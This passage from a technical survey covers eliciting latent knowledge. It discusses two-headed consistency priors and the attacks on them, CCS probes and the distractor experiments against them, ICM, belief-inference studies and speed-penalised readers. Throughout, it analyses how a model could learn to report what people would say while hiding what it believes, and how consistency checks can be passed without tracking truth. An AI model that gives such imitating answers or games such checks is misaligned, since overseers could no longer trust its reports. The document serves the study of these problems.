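Hubinger examined the first part of the proposal, which aims only to remove f−'s advantage. He treated the problem as a game in which a defender proposes a prior and an honest model, and an attacker looks for an unwanted model with a shorter description. Both models must fit the training data perfectly.

He also rewrote the two heads as one answer head and one check head, f?, which outputs true or false. The second stage then draws parameters until f? is true. In the honest model, f? tests whether f+ and f− agree. With K for description length, W for the world model and R for the bits that the check saves, the costs are:

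- honest model: K(W) + K(f−) + K(f+) − R
- imitating model: K(W) + K(f−)

The honest model ties if R equals K(f+). R is at most the length of the simplest human model that passes the check, and the defender treats the two as approximately equal.

The procedure's main weakness is that the first stage can impose any condition on the second, using only the bits needed to write the condition down. An imitating model can therefore also save bits with a condition of its own.

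**Bit-splitting.** The defender's argument assumes that the first stage can specify everything except H, with no extra penalty for dividing the parameters' changes this way. Under the squared-distance prior, changing a parameter by d in a single stage incurs a penalty of d², but changing it by d/2 in each stage incurs only d²/2. The prior therefore favours spreading every change across both stages, whereas the argument requires the first stage to leave H unspecified. If the penalty were proportional to distance, it would be the same either way and the problem would disappear. Hubinger had no satisfactory solution, but suggested a network whose two sets of parameters can grow as needed, with a penalty proportional to their size. He thought this would not be hard to build.

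**Composition with another condition.** An attacker can leave the whole world model to the second stage and have f? test whether the statements it deduces are logically consistent. Most random world models would fail, so this simple test could save many bits on W. The defender can require both consistency and agreement, but the two conditions may rule out many of the same models, in which case agreement saves fewer additional bits. If consistency already determined 3,000 bits' worth of correct language use, agreement would save only 7,000 more. The honest model would still be 3,000 bits behind, because the first stage specifies f+ before the consistency condition can reduce the number of bits f+ needs.

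Hubinger proposed a prior with many rounds of conditions, so that the model could satisfy consistency first and specify f+ afterwards. He did not finish the analysis. Even if the new prior worked, the conditions might still overlap, and he expected the procedure to be hard to implement.

**Dataset conditioning.** Suppose part of each training input is predictable from the rest, as later frames of a video are from earlier ones. An attacker can make f? require the world model to predict those parts correctly on every example in the dataset. This condition could determine most of W, including how people use language, so that agreement would save almost nothing. Information about the dataset enters the prior because the second stage discards draws according to how they perform on the dataset. Hubinger considered this probably the most serious problem for the original proposal.

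### Checking every possible input

To stop this leak, Hubinger changed the prior so that f? has to be true for every possible input and question. The dataset matters only later, when the first head has to fit the answers. Developers can't test every input, so they would train a second network as an adversary to look for inputs where f? is false.

An attacker who still wants the world model to predict real data now needs a test that separates real inputs from all others. That test would probably have to contain most of the world model, so there would be no net saving.

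Hubinger found that cryptographic signatures might provide a shortcut. Anyone can verify a signature with a public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. If the dataset contains documents signed by one person, the attacker's condition could require correct predictions only on inputs with a valid signature. An adversary that has seen the dataset can present the real documents but cannot forge others, so the condition forces the world model to learn how that person writes. The savings from this condition may again overlap with the savings from agreement. An adversary that has never seen the dataset could not produce a valid signature, so the condition would save nothing, but training an adversary without access to the dataset might be impossible in practice.

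Checking all inputs also creates a new difficulty, because people are wrong or confused about many of them and an honest model should disagree with people there. The check therefore has to require that f+ and f− agree or that the human would not understand the case. If "understand" means that the human gives the right answer, this condition becomes "they agree, or they disagree", which is always true. "Understand" has to mean instead that the human should understand the case. Hubinger had no short definition of this, though he suspected that one exists.

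**Human models that avoid hard events.** The remaining attacks change H. Human behaviour is complicated in some situations that never appear in the training data, such as being a million years old. A small change to H could make it predict that people never choose to live that long. The second stage would then not need to specify what such a person would say, and the model would still fit the data. The model would be simpler because it predicts a simpler world, so it would be wrong about what people do.

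Christiano had already noticed this incentive. He proposed treating the honest head as fixed when calculating how to reduce disagreement, a technique called a stop-gradient. Training could then bring the heads together only by changing the predicted human answers, and would not reward making the honest answers simpler. He thought this made the procedure much more likely to work, but he was very uneasy about it because he could no longer describe it as a whole as a random draw from a prior.

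Hubinger found a random process that seemed to do the same thing. It used an old copy of the parameters wherever the stop-gradient applied. In his analysis, it gave the intended human model a factor-of-two advantage over one that avoids events. Severe cases could still overcome that advantage, and he suspected, but had not shown, that repeating the process would increase the factor. One step also requires drawing uniformly from all possible models, which is probably impossible with neural networks.

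The attack Hubinger called "rocks for brains" exploits the exception for cases people would not understand. A human model that understands nothing passes the check on every input. Training would not end up with this model, because it could not fit the training data, but its existence still limits the saving. R can be no larger than the length of the simplest human model that passes. If a person with a rock for a brain takes 10 bits to describe, the check saves at most 10 bits, leaving the honest model at least 9,990 bits behind.

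Hubinger also described a version that does fit the data. It uses a detailed human model for questions about people and an ignorant one for everything else, which makes it simpler than the correct model of a person. He considered this problem basically fatal to the version of the method that checks every input. The original method avoids the problem by checking only trusted questions, but it is vulnerable to dataset conditioning.

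To avoid this problem, he suggested applying the check only to basic facts about the world, picked out by a rule that does not refer to the human model. He thought such a rule would not be very difficult to find, but did not give one. The rule would also need to cover enough of the language for agreement to save all of f+'s bits.

### When the model and the human describe the world differently

Even a check that resists these attacks may fail if the predictor and the people questioning it use different concepts. Christiano described this case in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021). Suppose the predictor represents the world as states s′, perhaps arrangements of small moving parts, while a person thinks in states s made of whole objects. An honest answerer needs a translation c from s′ to s. It works out the probable states s′, applies c, and answers from the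 result.

The reader can instead translate through observations, much as the human simulator does in the vault example. It uses the predictor's state to generate a video, then answers from the human state that best explains the video. In the example from *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, someone has hacked the camera to show a cat in a room that has none, so the reader reports a cat.

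The two-headed procedure may not help here, because the alternative to the honest model no longer simply points to the labeller's answer. In Christiano's comparison, the honest model has to specify c, while the alternative has to specify the human's world model. The alternative can save bits too, because both world models describe the same world and must make similar predictions. If people learn roughly the simplest world model that predicts their ordinary experience, a simplicity prior is well suited to finding it. Nothing suggests that c would be as easy to specify. Christiano found it very plausible that the alternative is simpler, though he was unsure of the argument and did not think human cognition works that simply.

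Christiano considered requiring the translation to preserve the effects of changes. If the camera turns slightly left, translating the new state should give the same result as translating the old state and then turning the camera in the human's model. A reader that relies on the hacked video would behave erratically under such changes, because a slightly worse hack would suddenly reveal that the cat is missing. But the developers would first need to know what "turn the camera" corresponds to in the predictor's states, and he could not find a way to learn this without going back through the observations.

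### Training the heads with gradient descent

The integral in the posterior takes a lot of computation. For each candidate θ₁, the developers would have to find out how many second-stage networks pass the check, which means running one optimisation inside another. Christiano proposed alternating small steps instead, as in generative adversarial networks, where two networks train against each other. Each step would train θ₂ in the usual way, and then θ₁ would change so that the step on θ₂ reduced the disagreement between the heads as much as possible. He was fairly optimistic that this could be made about as efficient as ordinary training.

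Nobody appears to have published an implementation of the full procedure, even for a small problem. Researchers have fine-tuned existing networks to give consistent answers, but a consistency penalty alone lacks the term that offsets the complexity of specifying f+.

The order in which gradient descent learns things is another difficulty. The bit accounting compares complete models, in which the honest head is already there to narrow down H. During training, however, the predictor may learn H before the honest head is good enough for the check to be useful. If the training data include brain scans, for example, the network could learn the details of the human model from those rather than from how people answer questions. Once the network has learned H, the check can't save any bits, so imitation takes another 1,000 bits and honesty another 10,000, as in ordinary training.

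The alternating steps do not avoid this problem. Christiano had hoped that θ₁ would make each training step easier to predict, so that the savings would build up gradually. But θ₁ cannot help predict the steps that learn H until it contains a useful part of f+, and gradient descent gets little signal to learn that part before it brings any benefit.

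## Checking a trained model for logical consistency

Christiano's two-headed check would have to run during training. Researchers can also apply a consistency check to a trained predictor, by searching its activations for a quantity that follows the same logical rules as truth. For example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a method that reads out the predictor's beliefs should not mark both as true.

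This search needs no answers from people, so it works the same way whether or not people know them. It also leaves the reader no labelling mistakes to fit, which removes one of the two reasons why training may favour the imitating answerer. But it finds the predictor's beliefs only if little else in the activations passes the consistency test.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels in four steps:

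1. Take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). The two texts are a contrast pair.
2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).
3. Normalise the activations. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each normalised activation into a number p between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true.

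Normalisation is necessary because the texts in a pair differ in their last word, "Yes" or "No", as well as in whether they are true. A probe that detected only the last word would give every "Yes" text a 1 and every "No" text a 0. These values would be perfectly consistent but wouldn't show which text is true. Subtracting the averages removes the constant difference between "Yes" and "No" texts.

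The loss for one pair is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term measures confidence and is small when at least one of the texts gets a probability near zero. Without the second term, a probe could reach zero loss by giving every text 0.5. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and the answer is "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

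The table applies this loss to three invented probes. One tracks the truth, one is undecided, and one detects only whether the question mentions an animal.

| Probe | Question | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Truth | Are cats mammals? | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.0009 | 0.0064 | 0.0073 | Yes (right) |
| Truth | Are whales fish? | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.0009 | 0.0064 | 0.0073 | No (right) |
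| Undecided | Either | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| Animal | Are cats mammals? | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.0009 | 0.0064 | 0.0073 | Yes (right) |
| Animal | Are whales fish? | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.0009 | 0.0064 | 0.0073 | Yes (wrong) |

The loss rules out the undecided probe but does not distinguish the truth probe from the animal probe. It also does not determine which side of 0.5 means "true", since a probe that gets every answer backwards is just as consistent. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and kept the more accurate one, so their evaluation used labels for this one choice. They also described a way to choose without labels, using conjunctions ("A and B").

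### Results against zero-shot answering

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, choosing the ending of a story and answering questions about a passage. They compared CCS with zero-shot answering, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. A calibrated version shifts the threshold so that the model gives each answer half the time. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

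Plain zero-shot answering was right 62.8% of the time, calibrated zero-shot answering 67.2% and CCS 71.2%. A supervised probe, trained on the correct labels, reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot answering and the probe. CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answering. On RoBERTa, however, CCS scored 62.1%, below the 64.3% for calibrated zero-shot answering.

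Another test comes closer to separating what a model represents from what it outputs. The prompt began with several incorrectly answered questions, which might lead the model to answer incorrectly too. These examples had little effect on most of the models, but the zero-shot accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

So the probe does not just repeat the model's output. But people can answer the questions in these datasets, and on such questions the honest and imitating answerers agree. A probe that tracked what a sensible person would say about a film review would also score well and ignore the misleading examples.

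### Why any feature can satisfy the loss

Proponents of CCS expected that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss alone does not justify this expectation.

Their first theorem takes any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and defines a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term, min{h, 1 − h}², is also zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answers are just the values of h. The animal probe in the table is a slightly less confident example.

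The second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. It uses a corrected confidence term,

min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²,

because the original looks only for outputs near 0 and so favours low numbers. Now take any probe, choose any set of questions, and replace p with 1 − p for both texts of each chosen question. The quantity inside the consistency term changes sign, so its square stays the same. The confidence term takes the minimum of the same four numbers as before. The loss is unchanged, but the answers to the chosen questions have flipped. For 1,000 questions, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers can therefore have the same loss as the correct set.

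These theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can compute them from a real model's activations or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out both limits and tested experimentally which features the method finds in practice.

### Distractor words and Alice's opinion

In most of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each probe from 50 random starting points. Besides CCS, they tested two standard methods that don't use logical consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two clusters.

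In the first experiment, the model read film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. All three methods identified the review's sentiment well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) when it was added. PCA and k-means separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts instead. Many of the CCS probes did the same, some with 100% accuracy, while other CCS probes found neither distinction.

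The next experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This happened after one mention of her view in Chinchilla and in T5, a model with 11 billion parameters. In a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions, the effect was clear only after about five mentions.

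In a third experiment, Alice sorted texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt included this information but not her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting points. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, and the instruction-tuned T5 showed no such effect.

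Small changes to ordinary prompts also affected the probes' accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from people and models, the probes were more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. Someone without the correct answers would have no principled way to choose between these prompts.

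*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to CCS's assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference between the texts in a pair once normalisation has removed the difference between the final "Yes" and "No". Its method sorts the activations into clusters without using labels and then normalises within each cluster. This can remove a distinction such as Banana against Shed without anyone having to recognise it first, but it does not distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge that the model simulates.

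### Whether the distractor probes have a low loss

A defender of CCS can object that these experiments do not show that the distractors pass the consistency check. A direction that detects "Banana" gives the same output for both texts in a pair, because both end in that word. If both outputs are 1, the corrected loss is 1, four times the loss of the undecided probe. To get a low loss, the probe needs a direction that puts "positive, Banana" and "negative, Shed" on one side and "positive, Shed" and "negative, Banana" on the other. A linear probe can use this combination of two unrelated facts only if the model represents it.

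The corresponding direction for Alice is more natural, because it marks whether the label matches her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may detect only whether the two words are the same, rather than what Alice believes.

A probe can have high accuracy and still have a high loss, because its answer depends only on which of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) is larger. Suppose a probe gives 0.51 and 0.49 for Banana prompts and the reverse for Shed prompts. It detects the word with 100% accuracy, but its loss is 0.24, about the same as the undecided probe's. The plots for these experiments show accuracy, not loss. They also include probes from every starting point, whereas Burns and colleagues trained ten probes and kept the one with the lowest loss. Keeping only the lowest-loss probe might have removed some distractor probes from these results.

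This defence helps least in the Banana experiment on film reviews, where the probes' accuracy on sentiment was at chance and there seems to have been no truth probe to choose. It is more plausible in the experiment where Alice dislikes companies, because about half the probes there gave the right answer. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the loss of the distractor probes with that of a supervised truth probe on the same activations.

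Even with a successful defence, the consistency term would contribute little. PCA ignores consistency, but its predictions agreed with those of CCS more often than expected from their accuracies alone. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation that PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. Most of the benefit seems to come from building contrast pairs and looking for the largest remaining difference.

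### Checking negated and opposite statements

CCS tests only one kind of negation, the switch from "Yes" to "No" at the end of a text. The animal probe would answer "Yes" both to "Are cats mammals?" and to "Are cats not mammals?", but the loss never compares the two questions. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learns features that don't correlate with truth. Farquhar and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth.

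*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) extended the test to pairs of opposing statements. Each pair has a safe statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and a harmful one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". In some pairs one statement is the other with "not" added, and in others the two are worded independently. Each statement is tested once with "Yes" added and once with "No" added. A CCS probe therefore gives four probabilities per pair, s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one.

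Their contradiction index is

s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻.

The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If s⁺ is 0.85 and h⁺ is 0.88, and the "No" texts get the remaining probability, the index is 0.77. If s⁺ is 0.92 and h⁺ is 0.14, it is 0.20.

Another measure, polar consistency, tests whether accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other. It averages (s⁺ − h⁻)² and (s⁻ − h⁺)², and makes the result negative if the probe's output is higher for the safe statement with one ending and for the harmful statement with the other. A perfectly coherent probe scores zero, but so does one that outputs 0.5 for everything, so this measure is useful only together with the contradiction index. Neither measure changes if the probe's outputs for the two statements are swapped, so they show whether the probe treats the statements as opposites but not which one it accepts.

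Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened scores for models whose activations had separated safe from harmful statements, but not for models without a robust separation. The probes in the first group therefore seem to have responded to the meaning of the negation and not just to an extra word.

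This kind of check can rule out the animal probe, but it cannot distinguish the model's own belief from one it is imitating, because a person who accepts the safe statement will usually also reject the harmful one.

### When a person's opinions are as consistent as the model's

The deeper objection to consistency checks is that a capable language model has to represent what many people think to predict what they write, and each person's opinions are roughly consistent. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that more consistency conditions would remove crude distractors such as "Banana" but not the simulated beliefs of other people. In the blackmail example, a labeller who thinks nobody is blackmailing Alice also rejects the statement that somebody is, so a probe for the labeller's opinion passes the negation test as easily as a probe for the predictor's belief.

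Burns replied that a model may represent only a few such features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own view. They could find one consistent feature, search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until they find no more. Choosing among as many as 1,024 candidates would take only ten more bits of information. Questions that nobody can answer might provide some of those bits, because a feature for human opinion should stay near 0.5 on them, while a feature for the model's belief could be near 0 or 1.

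Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model can predict internet text better if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. The test with hard questions also works only if people know when they don't know the answer. Alice's labellers are confident that nobody is blackmailing her, so both features give a confident answer.

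Richer conditions might still separate the two if the model reasons more consistently than people do. The laws of probability require, for example, that

P(A and B) + P(A and not B) = P(A).

Suppose a labeller gives a probability of 0.30 that Alice will take the train, 0.20 that she will take it and it will rain, and 0.25 that she will take it and it will stay dry. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 0.45, so a reader that copies these judgements violates the condition by 0.15. If the predictor's own probabilities are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, a reader that reports them satisfies the condition. With enough conditions of this kind, the honest reader would have the lower loss.

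This works for mistakes in reasoning, but not for mistakes caused by missing evidence. A labeller who never saw the threatening letter can consistently believe that Alice is running errands, that nobody has threatened her and that she owes nobody money, so logical checks won't expose the error. The model could also represent an idealised labeller who lacks the same evidence but reasons without mistakes. Richer conditions would then favour the honest reader over an imitation of actual people, but not over an imitation of the idealised labeller.

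### Finding labels that predict one another

More recently, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) replaced simple logical rules with a measure of how easily the pretrained model can predict labels from one another. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that scores well on this measure, then trains the model on them. ICM does not read the model's activations.

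For a set of examples x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …, mutual predictability is

Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples and their labels).

P is the probability that the model gives to label yᵢ when the other labelled examples are in its prompt. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the labels follow one concept that the model recognises. But it can also be high when every label is the same, so the method penalises contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both labelled correct. The full score is α times mutual predictability minus the number of contradictions, with α usually set to 50 at the start.

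Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. Repair any contradictions this causes, choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with a certain probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

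The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on labels from different sources. In the mathematics task, the model judges whether a solution is correct. In the helpfulness task, it picks the better of two replies, and the comparison labels come from ordinary human annotators. In the authorship task, it picks which of two blog posts a man is more likely to have written. The CCS figures are for probes on the same benchmarks, using the best layer and the better of the two readings.

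| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Helpfulness (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Authorship | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | – |

ICM nearly matches training on correct labels and does far better than CCS. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to mutual predictability. Removing the logical rules lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, but on the helpfulness task it made the search nearly always give every example the same label.

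The authorship task is the best evidence that the method can go beyond what people know. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, against about 80% for ICM, so ICM's labels cannot be copies of those annotators' judgments. However, blog authors often reveal their gender elsewhere in their writing, and learning how gender relates to the rest of the text helps a model predict it. In Christiano's terms this information is accessible, because people can check it. The task shows that ICM can draw out an ability that the annotators lack, but not that it would give the right answer where people are consistently wrong.

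Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because it can find only concepts that are already salient to the model, and nothing in the model's concept of a good poem suggested the rule about the sun.

When people and the predictor disagree on a question, "what is true" and "what people think is true" may both be salient, and ICM will select whichever makes the labels more predictable. Suppose the model predicts each of 1,000 honest labels with probability 0.95 and each of 1,000 imitating labels with probability 0.96. The natural logarithms of these probabilities sum to −51.3 for the honest labels and −40.8 for the imitating ones. With α at 50, the imitating labels score more than 500 points higher. A single contradiction lowers the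 score by only a point or two, so a slight difference in predictability can outweigh hundreds of contradictions.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates methods such as ICM to description length. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and shows that maximising coherence is the same as minimising the behaviours' description length, with the pretrained model as the prior. A method without labels therefore still favours the answers that are shortest to describe, as a simplicity prior does. For a model pretrained on human writing, the shortest description of a set of answers may be "what a person would say".

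### Inferring one belief from many answers

If a model has a definite belief, it should show up in everything the model does with the question, not only in its direct answer. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one number could account for a model's responses to 16 different prompts about the same case.

They used 500 cases from each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher result. Three of the 16 prompts asked how likely the event was, including one that asked for an exact probability. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet. Some of these decisions were equivalent, so a consistent model would make the same choice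 whether it was told to act when the probability is at least 20%, offered a bet that wins four points or loses one, or told that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

The researchers represented the belief as a number z between 0 and 1. For each yes-no decision they assumed

logit P(act) = a + b × logit(z), with b above zero,

where logit(z) is log(z / (1 − z)). A stronger belief therefore always makes the action more likely. The model is as likely to act as not when logit(z) = −a/b. If b is 2 and a is 2.77, for example, that point is a belief of 20%. The researchers estimated a and b for each decision on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the probability questions and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse.

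They measured success with a concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker models scored much lower, and their decisions often changed with the wording. For example, they required a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent choice. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

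For the best models, the exact probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other answers, with performance measured as concordance above chance. Chance is 0.50, so if the inferred belief has a concordance of 0.90, a stated probability that recovers 90% of the performance has a concordance of 0.86. Asking a capable model directly therefore measures the belief behind its behaviour nearly as well as asking a long series of indirect questions.

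That belief can change while the model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A developer who wants to know what a model believes therefore has to specify a point in its reasoning.

The experiment measures how well a model's responses fit together, so a model that imitates a coherent person would also do well. It might give a 2% probability that somebody is blackmailing Alice, decline every bet on it and say there is no reason to warn her. The 2% probability would explain all of these responses, even if the model's activations encoded a confident prediction of blackmail.

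Two of the additional analyses bear on this possibility. Adding a second latent number did not improve the predictions, though it might have if some answers had reflected the model's own view and others a view it was imitating. But all 16 prompts asked about the same event in much the same setting, so there was little opportunity for the two views to differ. Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the decisions contained information about the true outcome beyond what z explained. In the most capable models, this excess was below 5% of the rate at which the outcome occurred. These models were therefore acting on little knowledge that their inferred belief left out, but the test could not detect knowledge that affected none of the 16 answers.

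## Direct extraction: how to constrain the reader

Christiano's third strategy, direct extraction (H → f+), extracts the honest answerer from the human model H or builds it from pieces of H. In a broader sense, the term also covers readers that developers fit to the activations of the predictor F. Many readers fit the labellers' answers equally well, and requiring logical consistency does not rule out a reader that reports what an idealised labeller would think, so developers need another constraint. They can ask people whether a translation between the predictor's activations and ordinary language makes sense, or penalise the reader for how it computes its answers.

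### Replacing the network's prior with a human one

Christiano thought direct extraction would naturally take the form of imitative generalisation, a method he had proposed in 2020. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him, explains the method in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with the task of identifying dog breeds in photographs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in the unlabelled ones stand on grass. A network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that it is any picture with many white pixels in the lower half. Both rules fit the labelled photographs, so which one the network learns depends on its prior, and it may well learn the pixel rule even though a person would favour the one about the dog.

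Imitative generalisation puts the person's prior into the training objective. It looks for the instructions z that maximise

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

Prior(z) is how plausible people find the instructions. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to label y for photograph x if they took the instructions as correct, and the sum runs over the labelled photographs. The procedure has four steps:

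1. People judge candidate instructions and use them to label photographs. Comparing two options is easier for them than stating probabilities.
2. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, because the search needs far more of them than people can supply.
3. The search looks for the z with the highest total. As z changes, people supply new judgements so that the models stay accurate for the current instructions.
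4. People use the best instructions to label a sample of the unlabelled photographs, and a final model learns from those labels.

The networks only ever imitate people on the kind of example they trained on. People make the step from snow to grass.

A list of written instructions would have to be extremely long to contain everything a vision model has learned. Barnes therefore suggests that z could be a neural network with annotations, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". For the predictor F, the annotations would translate between activations and language. People then have to use their prior to reject false annotations. For example, if the supposed husky detector responds to the snow detector and to nothing about ears, tail or coat, a person can reject the annotation even though it fits every labelled photograph.

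This works only if some set of annotations lets people understand the network well enough to judge it. That is plausible for a network that recognizes dogs but much less clear for one that predicts how proteins fold. The search also has to be nearly as easy as ordinary training, or developers will not use it.

Christiano and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the best predictive model has no variable for anything people recognise. Someone who adopted that model could predict the vault's video but could no longer say where the diamond was. They compare this situation to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our universe. People might find the part of the code that corresponds to a diamond and feel sure they were right, but nobody has described how to recognise the right correspondence in an arbitrary model, so people would still need a reader.

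### A reader that has to be fast

The other kind of constraint does not require people to understand the predictor. In the research note that set out the three strategies, Christiano considered a reader E(Z, Q) that sees only the activations Z and the question Q. The full question-answering model is then

G(X, Q) = E(Z(X), Q).

The developers train E on answers that people can judge and penalise it heavily for the computation it uses, for example by searching for the smallest circuit that answers well.

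A speed penalty should work against the imitating answerer because it is short to describe but slow to run. To say whether the diamond is in the vault, it has to work out everything a person would infer from the video. The honest answerer only has to find the diamond in a state that F has already computed. Christiano expected that a reader trained with a speed penalty would not run a model of a person, since storing the relevant facts about how people answer would be faster.

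There is also reason to think a fast honest reader exists. Suppose F reasons by deducing new sentences from existing ones in an internal language. Some part of F must read those sentences quickly enough to make the next deduction, so the information cannot be very hard to extract.

The comparison between F and E is imperfect. F's parts developed together, so one part can learn to produce representations that another can easily use, whereas E has to work with the activations as they are. F may also reuse the same parameters many times and spend a long time processing its own representation, while E has to be fast. Christiano found it totally unclear which architecture would suit E. He also expected that developers would have to train E alongside F, because by the end of training F's activations might be too strange for gradient descent to find a reasonable decoding. Keeping E separate from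 the human model also gives up parameter sharing, with the instability described earlier.

Even without these problems, an honest reader may be slower than one that simulates a person. Christiano and colleagues point out that translation can take more computation as the predictor grows, while simulating a person need not. Their example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, but people see only how many cells are alive in each large block and think in terms of moving objects. An honest reader has to compare every cell with the pattern for an object, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. Simulating a person means reasoning about whole objects, which slows down much more gradually and is faster for large enough patterns.

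A penalty on description length fails in the same way, because the honest reader has to store the whole pattern. The speed penalty has the further advantage that the honest reader can reuse the inferences F has already made about the state of the world, which can be extremely hard to make from observations. To use this advantage, the training questions would need to be hard to answer from the video, easy to answer from F's state, and still possible for people to label. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset exists.

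### When the predictor already contains the imitating answer

Christiano thought the biggest problem was that E might not need to simulate a person, because F may have done so already. F predicts a world with people in it, and some of them may be thinking about how a labeller would answer. E could copy their finished answer, which is faster than translating. An adversary in that world could also work out answers that would score well in training, so that E learns to copy them and can be misled later.

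F runs without access to the question, which gives some protection against E copying a prepared answer. But if F's state includes a long description of the scene in ordinary language, E can copy the answer to almost any question from it. Developers could also make good answers harder to prepare in advance, for instance by having evaluators consult a model as large as F. Christiano did not want to rely on F never computing something E could copy, so he looked for ways to make copying harder.

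**Shorter computational histories.** Suppose an attacker sees a cat and writes "There is a cat in the room". F has to represent the cat before it can predict the sentence. Developers could therefore penalize E for all the computation behind the activations it reads, as well as for its own. Say F needs 1,000 operations to work out that there is a cat and another 5,000 to predict the sentence, while E needs 200 operations to interpret the cat's state but only 10 to read the sentence. The penalty would then count 1,200 operations for interpreting the cat's state and 6,010 for reading the sentence.

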